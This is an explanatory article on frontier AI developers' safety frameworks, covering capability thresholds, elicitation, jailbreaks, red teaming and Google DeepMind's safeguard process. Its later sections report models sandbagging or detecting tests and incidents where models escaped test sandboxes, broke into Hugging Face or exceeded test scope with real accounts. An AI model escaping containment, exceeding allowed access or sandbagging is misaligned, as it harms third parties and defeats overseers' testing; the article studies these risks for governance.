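# Frontier AI safety frameworks and adversarial testing

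## What a developer safety framework is

A safety framework is a document that states which abilities an AI developer would consider dangerous in a model, how the company will look for them, and what it must do before releasing a model that has them. The companies that publish these documents mostly build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific review of AI risks, classifies frameworks as tools for managing specified risks and notes that many of the measures in them are voluntary.

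Developer safety frameworks address a small part of what can go wrong with a chatbot. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe harm and, since April 2026, some harm that Google rates as significant but less than severe. Google's other safety policies cover the rest.

### The common structure

Companies use different terms for much the same steps. A developer first names a harm. In the fullest comparison of these frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found that the most common harms were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. For each harm, the company then works out a plausible way the model could lead to it, called a threat model.

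The developer then decides how capable a model would have to be to open that route, and records this level as a capability threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, looks for the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need to cause the harm. Thresholds for misuse are usually based on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model that recites a chemistry textbook gives very little uplift. The first edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) therefore gave its lowest risk rating to a model whose information about weapons was about as useful as textbooks and search engines.

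The next step is testing. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and reassesses later versions if they have improved enough to change the earlier judgement. Models can improve between rounds of tests, so developers try to set a warning level somewhat below the threshold.

If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to apply safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards trained into the model, so a developer that cannot secure its weights cannot rely on its other safeguards. The rest apply while the model is in use. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for layers of these safeguards, each designed to catch what the previous one missed. Access controls limit who can use each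 version of the model. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to spot dangerous content, check each request and each answer as it appears. Slower, more thorough monitoring then checks the answers afterwards. Finally, staff look for attacks that got past the other layers and fix the weaknesses that let them through.

The developer must then attack its safeguards to find out whether they work. Someone in the company must decide whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is low enough. Under its 2023 rule, OpenAI scored each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and would release only models that scored medium or below with their safeguards in place. At Google DeepMind, which has no such scale, an internal governance body reviews the residual risk and, for the more dangerous capabilities, a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is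 safe enough for its stated use.

Developers continue monitoring after release. Users may find a way past the safeguards that no tester thought of, or an incident may show that the company misjudged the threat, and either can lead the developer to repeat earlier steps. Developers can also require safety reviews before stages other than public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders), with tests of both the model and its safeguards at each stage and a safety review before the next.

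### Jailbreaks and red teaming

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. For example, a public library might put a chatbot on its website that can discuss any detective novel on the shelves but is set up never to reveal the murderer. If a reader asks for the murderer's name, is refused, and keeps rewording the question until the chatbot gives the name on the ninth attempt, she has jailbroken it.

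Her wording may work for that one novel and no other. If she finds a reusable approach that gets her the ending of nearly every detective story in the collection, she has a universal jailbreak. "Universal" refers to one domain, so the same approach might not get her other readers' borrowing records. Whether a jailbreak can be reused matters a good deal for frameworks, because severe harm rarely depends on a single answer. A person attempting something as difficult as a weapon would need correct answers to many questions. If each question takes a new jailbreak, the attacker loses time and risks detection at every step.

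The library would rather find the trick before the reader does, so it pays people to play the reader for a week and report whatever works. This is red teaming, a term borrowed from military exercises. Programs can do it as well as people. (The word has a second use, which can confuse: Google DeepMind also lists red teaming among its measures for protecting weights, and there the testers attack the company's computers and leave the model alone.)

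The strength of the evidence from a red-team test depends on the attackers' skill and how long they spend, so some frameworks specify the kind of attacker that safeguards must withstand. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has four levels of safeguards, which METR quotes. At the second level, even a determined person should be unable to get weapons advice reliably. At the fourth, the safeguards should withstand a concerted effort backed by a state.

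### Two kinds of adversarial test

The illustration has so far assumed that the chatbot can name the murderers, but it may not be able to. Its training data may have included reviews of the novels but none of the last chapters. To find out, the library's staff switch off the rule about endings, ask the chatbot directly, and give it all the help they can think of. This is capability elicitation, which means testing what a model can do at its most capable, usually with safeguards reduced or removed. In safeguard testing, the staff switch the rule back on, so that they are testing the version readers will use, and try to get past the rule.

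The two tests have four possible combinations of results:

| | The safeguards hold | Attackers get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot name the murderer | No ending leaks, because there is none to leak | The attackers get an answer, and it is a wrong guess |
| The model can name the murderer | No ending leaks, as long as the safeguards go on holding | The ending leaks |

A good result on the elicitation test puts the library in the top row, but its safeguards may still be worthless, and it may discover this only when it installs a chatbot trained on more books. A good result on the safeguard test puts the library in the left column, but the chatbot may still contain the ending of every book in the building. In that case, one new jailbreak would move the library from the bottom left to the bottom right, the only cell where harm occurs. The library needs both results to know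 how far it is from that cell.

Careless testing can also confuse a working safeguard with a missing capability. If the staff test for capability with the rule still switched on, the chatbot may decline to answer and they may record that it does not know. METR says this is why elicitation has to look past refusals, since somebody may later discover a jailbreak that exposes a capability hidden by refusal training. Anthropic therefore told its researchers, in a passage of its 2025 policy that METR quotes, to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights could happen, and to test models without the safety training that might obscure what they can do. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a red team may find nothing either when the safeguards are strong or when the model lacks the capability.

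OpenAI's 2023 framework had separate scores for "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" risk. It measured the first on models without safeguards, sometimes including versions trained specially for the misuse in question, and the second on models with safeguards in place. OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on both. This tests the safeguards only if someone also tries to get around them, because refusing a plainly worded test question doesn't show that a model would withstand an attacker. OpenAI did say that it would test for the worst known case on both versions.

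The word "pass" needs care because Google DeepMind (2024), in the first edition of its framework, used it in the opposite of its everyday sense. A model passed an early warning evaluation when it showed the worrying ability, whereas in everyday speech a model passes a safety test when nothing bad turns up.

The two tests provide separate evidence, but in a framework the result of the first affects how much depends on the second. Under Google DeepMind's current rules, a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk, and the formal assessment of its safeguards never begins. Weak elicitation can therefore understate a model's capabilities and also prevent the safeguard test that might have caught the problem. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the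 model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that there was a low risk it had seriously underestimated its models. Even good elicitation doesn't establish an upper limit on what a model may be able to do. OpenAI treats any single round as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use models that have already been released.

### How the frameworks came about

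METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the original commitment as not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, becoming the third frontier company to have one, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google called that first edition exploratory and hoped to have it in operation by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to arrive.

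In the same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI developers, and agreed to publish their own frameworks. Four more joined later. METR had three policies to compare in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025 (METR, 2025): those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Minimax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute as signatories that had not yet published anything. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

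In December 2025, METR still counted twelve developers with a safety framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cited that tally in July 2026 without making a new one, so the figure is best treated as a count for 2025. A new count might well be higher, since laws in California and the European Union now require some developers to have a framework.

The contents have moved more than the count. Anthropic (2026) released a thorough rewrite of its policy in February 2026, and had reached version 3.4 by July. Google's version 3.1 dates from April 2026 and was still the newest in late September, as Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*; the breach was a break-in by OpenAI's own agents,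 during a test, at a company that hosts AI models. METR's comparison describes the editions of late 2025, then, and some of its entries may no longer hold. It remains the best overview of what the twelve companies promised:

| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the deployed model | 12 |
| Accountability, such as internal oversight or outside review | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
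| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 |

METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure. In the bottom row, only seven of the twelve companies stated an intention to draw out everything a model can do before judging it, though all twelve promised safeguards. Magic and xAI set capability thresholds without that intention, so one of their models could score below a threshold because testers had not drawn out its full capabilities. METR has no separate row for safeguard testing. It treats red teaming as part of the first element, so its totals don't show how many of the twelve had committed to attacking their own safeguards before release.

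## Capability thresholds and how developers decide a model has reached one

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic usually define a capability threshold in a sentence or two of ordinary English. Their staff decide from test results whether a model now fits that description, so the decision depends a good deal on the wording.

### The wording of the thresholds

Google DeepMind uses two levels of capability threshold. A model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. A model at a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which is lower, may pose a heightened risk of harm that is significant but not severe. For misuse, Google has CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attack and harmful manipulation, but a TCL only for CBRN.

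OpenAI also has two levels, separated by how new the danger is. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). The table paraphrases the definitions closely. A "zero-day" exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a "hardened" system has good defences.

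| Threshold | What the model can do | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|
| Google, CBRN TCL | Gives uplift to actors with low to medium resources in reference scenarios | Material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
| Google, CBRN CCL | Gives uplift to actors with low to medium resources in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Google, cyber CCL | Gives sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
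| Google, manipulation CCL (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Much more likely and more frequent attacks by non-state actors |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without a human | Possibly millions of deaths |
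| OpenAI, cyber, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | More attacks of existing kinds, upsetting the balance between attack and defence |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Without human intervention, develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems; or, given only a high-level goal, devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | Catastrophe caused by a single actor |
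| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known kinds of weapon, and use them | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stands in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop novel weapons | Consequences comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

Google's two CBRN levels describe the same people getting the same kind of help in the same scenarios, but differ in the scale of the harm. Deciding which level a model has reached requires both measuring how much it helps someone of modest means and estimating how much damage the resulting attack would do. Google gives no figure separating "significant" harm from "severe" harm.

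OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or an economic loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 similarly indicates the scale of harm for novel weapons. These anchors only establish how bad the outcome has to be. Assessors must still judge how much help counts as "meaningful" at OpenAI or "significant" at Anthropic. Under Google's cyber CCL, uplift is "sufficient" if it adds expected harm at severe scale, but assessors have to work out how much uplift that takes.

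Uplift is measured against a baseline, and the three companies have chosen different ones. Google compares its model with a world that has no generative AI. OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold starts from the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, starts from the best AI models of 2023. Help that a chatbot could already give in 2023 would therefore count as uplift under Google's definition but not towards CB-2. A fixed baseline helps a company detect gradual increases in uplift. If it compared each model only with the previous one, it might find a small increase every time and miss how large the total had become.

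The companies also set thresholds for different risks. Anthropic has no threshold for cyber attack or manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm. Google kept manipulation, but calls its threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent. A model that reached Google's manipulation threshold would therefore not trigger a comparable procedure under Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework.

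### Google's assessment, step by step

Google calls its full assessment of a new frontier model a critical capability assessment. Most of the direct evidence comes from early warning evaluations. Staff start with a threat scenario, identify the abilities a model would need in order to contribute to it, and test for those abilities. The results indicate how close the model is to a TCL or CCL. Staff may also use outside evaluations and findings from Google's monitoring of models already in use.

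Google calls the warning level below each CCL an alert threshold. The gap between the two, the safety buffer, must be wide enough that no model crosses the CCL unnoticed before the next full assessment.

The buffer between the alert threshold and a CCL has to cover the progress models can make between assessments. Suppose experts place a CCL at 80 points on some test, models improve by 5 points a month, and the company runs a full assessment every three months. Models can gain 15 points between assessments, so the alert threshold has to be 65 or lower. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the company must either lower the threshold to 50 or run an assessment every six weeks. Google allows itself either response when progress makes the buffer inadequate.

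In practice, nobody has such precise numbers. Google's alert thresholds can be based on expert opinion as well as scores, and its framework doesn't specify the size of the buffer. Anthropic once specified a sixfold buffer but dropped it in October 2024 because it had concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. If the staff conclude that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, however, the plan may include resetting the alert threshold. This can be justified, because a test may turn out to be easier than the real task. But an outsider who learns only that Google raised a threshold cannot tell whether the test was poor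 or the company was reluctant to act on the result.

Later versions of the same model get a lighter check, usually after each new round of post-training (the training that turns a raw model into a usable product). Staff look at factors such as the version's size and general benchmark scores, and may run a shortened set of early warning evaluations, to decide whether it needs another full assessment. They compare it with the last version that had a full assessment, which accounts for small improvements that add up over several versions even if none would matter alone.

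Google can skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. A governance body must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL, and a model at a CCL also needs a safety case. Skipping the assessment is reasonable when the concern is misuse, because a few vetted testers are unlikely to be planning an attack, but vetting them does much less to prevent damage that the model might do by itself during testing.

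### Elicitation and its two errors

An attacker with months to work will usually get more out of a model than a tester who asks it each question once. Elicitation is the attempt to close that gap. Testers reduce the model's safeguards and connect it to tools and to scaffolding, software that lets it work through a task over many steps. They also give it more computation so it can reason for longer or make several attempts.

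OpenAI runs its capability tests at the model's most capable settings, with the best scaffolding available, on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If it intended to publish a model's weights, it would also retrain the model for the dangerous task, since anyone who downloaded the weights could do the same. Extra computation can change the results enough to make a single score misleading. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that family of models, therefore plots performance against the amount of reasoning.

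OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside evaluators, expert red-teamers or laboratory studies. The group may stop there if the automated scores are low, so a deep dive is most likely when they are high.

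Under-elicitation, the first error, happens when testers don't get the model to show everything it can do. Google DeepMind says its evaluations need to be conservative because other people may put far more effort into extracting a dangerous ability than the company puts into assessing the risk. AI research is an exception. The company doesn't expect outsiders to work much harder at that than it does, so it can also judge its models by how much they have sped up its own work.

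The second error can arise when a model recognises a test and performs differently in it. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for a model's ability and tendency to do this enough to invalidate the test. To address it, OpenAI either finds an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or assumes a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. For GPT-5.6, it included an outside evaluation of sandbagging by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

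Anthropic says it cannot give guarantees about misaligned models, meaning models with harmful aims of their own, partly because AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. It also worries that once models can automate AI research, AI systems may produce much of the evidence in a risk assessment, and analysts would have to consider whether the systems had tampered with it. Google has a TCL for "stealth and situational awareness", which covers a model's ability to discover details of its own setting and get around basic oversight. This ability would help a model notice when it is being tested.

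Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, seems harder to correct than testing with inadequate tools or too little computation. Improving the tools and adding computation raises the score of a model that isn't sandbagging, but doesn't show testers whether a model is sandbagging.

### Why developers write "cannot rule out"

Because of these two errors, a low score may mean that a model can't do something, or only that these testers failed to get the model to do it. The difference hardly mattered when models were plainly incapable, but it matters a good deal when scores approach a threshold. A developer may then be unable to show whether the model has crossed it.

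Companies usually express this position by saying they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI said this of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, some weeks before it rated the model Critical. Google uses the phrase in its definition of the stealth and situational awareness TCL, which a model reaches when Google cannot rule out that its abilities would let it significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. Anthropic made a related change in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

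In practice, developers apply safeguards before they have proved that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI says it is "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High for cyber attack and for biological and chemical risk, so it can apply the High safeguards without claiming to have proved the capability. This is a sound precaution because the proof might otherwise come from a real attack, but it means some models will get restrictions they don't need. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones did, and it acknowledges that they can inconvenience harmless users.

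"Cannot rule out" also does not specify a probability. A company could honestly use the phrase whether it thinks the chance that the model has crossed a threshold is 3 per cent or 60 per cent, so the phrase does not necessarily mean that the company considers the model dangerous.

The precaution is easier to take when the safeguards already exist. They did not exist for OpenAI's Critical level, where the 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. That requirement gives a company a strong reason to conclude that it can rule out the threshold, as OpenAI did for Sol in July 2026.

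### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

In an assessment published on 9 July 2026, OpenAI stated that Sol did not reach Critical because, in its tests, the model found vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. Elsewhere OpenAI explained that the tests involved the Chromium and Firefox browsers and that Sol produced no complete working exploit "under the conditions tested". It added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

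On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an unusually automated cyber attack. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the cyber abilities of Sol together with a more capable, unreleased model, with refusals reduced for the test. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help with the test. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed the hack, which lasted for days, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Booth writes that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited.

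Several AI safety experts interviewed by Nolan (2026) for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* said the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model looked very much like it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the framework suggested the same, since the system had worked independently over a weekend and chained together several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

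OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. OpenAI's later *GPT 5 6 August Updates* partly answers his questions by showing that the company still treated Sol as High and kept the same safeguards.

A model can meet the definition of Critical in two ways, and the case for the first is weak. The first requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, while the models broke out of one test environment and into one company. Johnston himself noted that the phrase about severity is open to dispute, since it might require deeper access than the models obtained.

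The second way fits much better. It requires a model to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had asked for "advanced exploitation" and "complex attack paths", according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, but the models had chosen Hugging Face themselves. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that they inferred it might hold clues to passing the evaluation. This fits the condition about a high-level goal, but the framework doesn't define "novel" or "hardened". The lower level, High, also includes automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The same break-in can therefore count as High or Critical, depending on how strong one thinks Hugging Face's defences were and how original the attack was.

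Some of the criticism of OpenAI also bears on this question. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Conger that OpenAI did not seem to have built an adequate sandbox, or isolated test environment. If she is right, escaping it took less skill, which supports OpenAI's rating but reflects poorly on its testing. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to the word "rogue" because OpenAI had directed the models to the task and given them access. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it has little effect on the rating because the definition of Critical assumes that somebody has given the model a goal.

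OpenAI's best argument is probably that it rated Sol alone, while Sol and a stronger model carried out the attack together. Nobody outside the company could say in July how much Sol contributed. The test results may also have been accurate, since a model could fail against a major web browser and still succeed against an ordinary company's network. On balance, the incident doesn't establish that Sol had reached Critical. The case that the unreleased model had reached Critical is considerably stronger, and that rating would have required OpenAI to halt the model's development.

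OpenAI's evidence that Sol had not reached the threshold looks weaker after the incident. A couple of failed attempts on browsers were little evidence of what Sol could do alongside another model, as OpenAI had acknowledged in its remark about combining tools. Barry (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, says that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had led the group to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack.

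A second disagreement concerns the safeguards required at High, the rating that everyone accepts as a minimum. The framework lists protections against a misaligned model among the safeguards for a High cyber model in large-scale internal use. Nolan reports that in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach High for cyber, critics said that OpenAI had left these protections out. OpenAI replied that they apply only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction, and that the model had not demonstrated this autonomy. The framework uses the quoted words in its description of the risk, not in its list of required safeguards. Models that worked by themselves for days would seem to meet even OpenAI's narrower condition, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

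### Tests that reached real systems

The Hugging Face break-in was one of at least three cases in 2026 in which a capability test affected systems outside the test. OpenAI (2026) described two others on 4 August, both in tests that outside evaluators ran with reduced safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began one of these evaluations on 25 July. It told the agents to attack a simulated network and deliberately gave them internet access, as a real attacker would have, but did not explicitly tell them what they were allowed to do online. AISI later counted 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, using real accounts and services. Sol was responsible for two, and models from another lab, which OpenAI did not name, were responsible for the other 17. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28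 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

The other case was an accident. Irregular, a security testing company, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. A target's invented name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the website there, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account. It also reported related incidents involving other labs' models in the same testing environment.

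Business Standard reports an earlier case in which a researcher urged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape an isolated computer and send a message. The model did so, then went further than asked and gained broad access to the internet.

Mulligan asked what such tests gain, and whether they are worth the risks if there is no other way to run them. Measures that make a test safer can also stop it from eliciting a model's full capabilities. AISI switched off the classifiers because they would have hidden some of what Sol could do, and left internet access on because an attacker would have it. Keeping the classifiers on and cutting off the internet would have made the test safer but more likely to underrate the model. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or lower safeguards, and how testers monitor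 and stop a run. None of those measures requires a weaker test, but stricter isolation might, unless testers can build a convincing imitation of the internet.

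## What Google DeepMind's framework requires

When Google's staff decide that a model has reached a threshold for misuse, they must follow a second procedure before anyone outside the company can use the model. Section 2.1.2 of Google DeepMind's framework describes this procedure, and it is the part of the framework that deals most directly with jailbreaks. The procedure applies at both the lower level (TCL) and the higher level (CCL), though Google asks for more evidence at the higher one.

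### The safeguard process

Staff first build safeguards aimed at the dangerous capability. Google gives six examples, none of them compulsory: training the model further to refuse, monitoring how people use it, moderating accounts, detecting and patching jailbreaks, verifying users, and offering bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Google says it may wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose the safeguards, because it can't always predict what will suit models more advanced than today's. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders have no list made in advance to check a finished model against.

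Staff then assess how robust the safeguards are "through testing (e.g. automated evaluations, red teaming)" and threat modelling. They alternate between building and testing, so a weakness found by a red team should lead to a better safeguard and another test. Their conclusions go into a residual risk assessment.

If the model has reached a CCL, staff must add a safety case, which may rest on much the same considerations as the residual risk assessment. Presumably the difference is that a reviewer can follow a safety case step by step and see where it might fail. However, Google doesn't prescribe a format.

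Next, "the appropriate governance function" reviews the model, and Google will release it outside the company only if the reviewers judge the residual risk acceptable. They look at how much the proposed release would increase the likelihood of harm, so a model that can be jailbroken fairly simply could still be approved if the attacker would gain little from it.

After release, Google may revise its assessment, safety case and safeguards in response to incidents or other monitoring. Staff must submit any material change in a safety case to the governance function. Google sets no deadline for these steps and doesn't specify any discovery, such as a universal jailbreak, that would oblige it to restrict or withdraw a model.

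The misuse process covers only external release, so Google's employees can use and continue developing a model that has reached the cyber CCL without applying these safeguards. Google considers its ordinary background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by insiders. But OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face began with an internal test and involved no malicious employee. Google handles that kind of risk under a parallel process for misalignment and AI research, which covers "high-risk" internal uses. The examples Google gives are building internal security infrastructure and automating research. They don't include cyber capability tests, although the definition is probably broad enough to cover them.

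### The five factors

Google says the residual risk assessment "could" take into account factors such as these:

- How effective the safeguards are. Google's example is a refusal rate and a resistance to jailbreaks that together suggest attackers are unlikely to get through.
- How likely misuse is and how much damage it would do, including the chance that somebody gets around the safeguards or switches them off, and the chance that the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
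- How widely Google plans to release the model, since a small private release may carry much less risk than a public one.
- What other companies' public models can already do, and how well protected they are.
- How often people have attempted this kind of misuse before, and how serious the attempts were.

Only the first item depends directly on adversarial testing, and the others can make up for a poor result. Google could decide that a model with mediocre resistance to jailbreaks is safe enough for fifty vetted companies. It could also release such a model to the public, on the grounds that a competitor's model already offers the same help with weaker safeguards.

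The last factor seems the least reliable. Google says its safeguards can be weaker if there are few recorded attempts at misuse. That works for common offences such as fraud, which leave plenty of data, but it works badly for biological attacks, because there may have been few attempts only because earlier models weren't much help.

"Could" also means that an assessor may leave a factor out. A serious assessment would almost certainly consider whether the safeguards work, and Google separately commits to assessing their robustness. But two assessors could give the same test result very different weight and both follow the framework.

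### Commitments and discretion

The process mixes firm promises with examples and possibilities, and the difference is easy to miss in continuous prose.

| Stage | What Google commits itself to | What Google leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Building safeguards | Developing a suite of safeguards aimed at the capability | Which safeguards, and how many |
| Assessing robustness | Testing and threat modelling | Whether the testing includes red teaming, who does it, for how long, and what result is good enough |
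| Safety case | Writing one if the model has reached a CCL | Its format and standard of proof; a TCL needs none |
| Review | No external release until the governance function accepts the residual risk | Who sits on that body, and what counts as acceptable |
| After release | Submitting material changes to a safety case for review | When to reassess, and what discovery would make it necessary |

The framework mentions red teaming only as an example, so Google could technically comply by running only automated tests. The company has set no maximum attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden help) and no minimum number of testing hours. It also doesn't promise that outsiders will attack the safeguards, and says it involves external parties where "required or appropriate".

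The author of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, who works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes a similar complaint about the people in charge. Version 3.1 introduced a section on governance, but it is a single paragraph. A reader can't learn from it who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens if internal teams disagree. The author also wants Google to specify when it will bring in outside experts and what information they will receive. (The post gives its author's own view and isn't an official position of GovAI.)

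These gaps make the framework difficult to violate. If a red team got past the safeguards in one attempt out of twenty, two governance bodies could reach opposite decisions about the release, and an outsider with the full test results could not show that either had broken the rules. Google more or less concedes this when it writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

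Leaving out the numbers is defensible. A company can meet almost any limit on attack success rate by hiring weak attackers, so a fixed figure could give false comfort. But this doesn't explain the other omissions. Google could name the body that decides, or promise a round of outside red teaming for every model that reaches a CCL, without waiting for the science of testing to improve.

Google also makes only limited promises to disclose what it finds. If a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments, which may include the results of robustness tests. This does not cover models whose safeguards Google judges adequate, although an independent look at the tests would be most useful for those models. Google will review the framework and its adherence to it at least once a year and report the results to its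 governance bodies, but it does not commit to publishing them.

### How the wording on testing changed

Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier safety* lists four versions of the company's framework, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. In one respect, the oldest version had the strictest language on testing. It described a series of safeguard levels. At a lower level, Google would red-team its safeguards periodically to see whether they were adequate. At a higher level, it would set a robustness target and release the model only after showing that the safeguards met it.

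The target was less of a constraint than it sounds, because Google had not yet decided which level each dangerous capability would require. Version 2.0 replaced the levels with a process much like today's, in which staff build safeguards, test them and submit a safety case to a governance body. This was an improvement in one way, because the review now applied to any model that reached a CCL. But the framework stopped setting a target before testing, and it has not done so since.

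Version 3.1 extended the process to models below the CCLs. The GovAI author points out that Google's earlier requirements applied mainly to models that might cause severe harm, while the new TCLs require safeguards and a residual risk assessment sooner. The author considers this good practice and thinks other companies should consider it. Somebody should now test the safeguards on a model at the biological TCL before release, whereas under the older rules that testing might not have begun by then. The framework remains as vague about how to test safeguards at the TCL as at the CCL.

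### Attacks on the model and attacks on the company

The framework's section on protecting weights also mentions red teaming, but there the testers attack the company's systems rather than the model. Google's *AI responsibility update* (2025) similarly distinguishes "security-focused" red teaming, which simulates real-world attacks, from "content-focused" red teaming, which looks for potential vulnerabilities and issues.

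Google uses a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research institute, for protecting model weights. Earlier versions of the framework recommended level 2 for models at a misuse CCL. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against dishonest insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Its measures may include "advanced red-teaming" that imitates such adversaries, including advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled hacking teams that can stay inside a network undetected for a long time.

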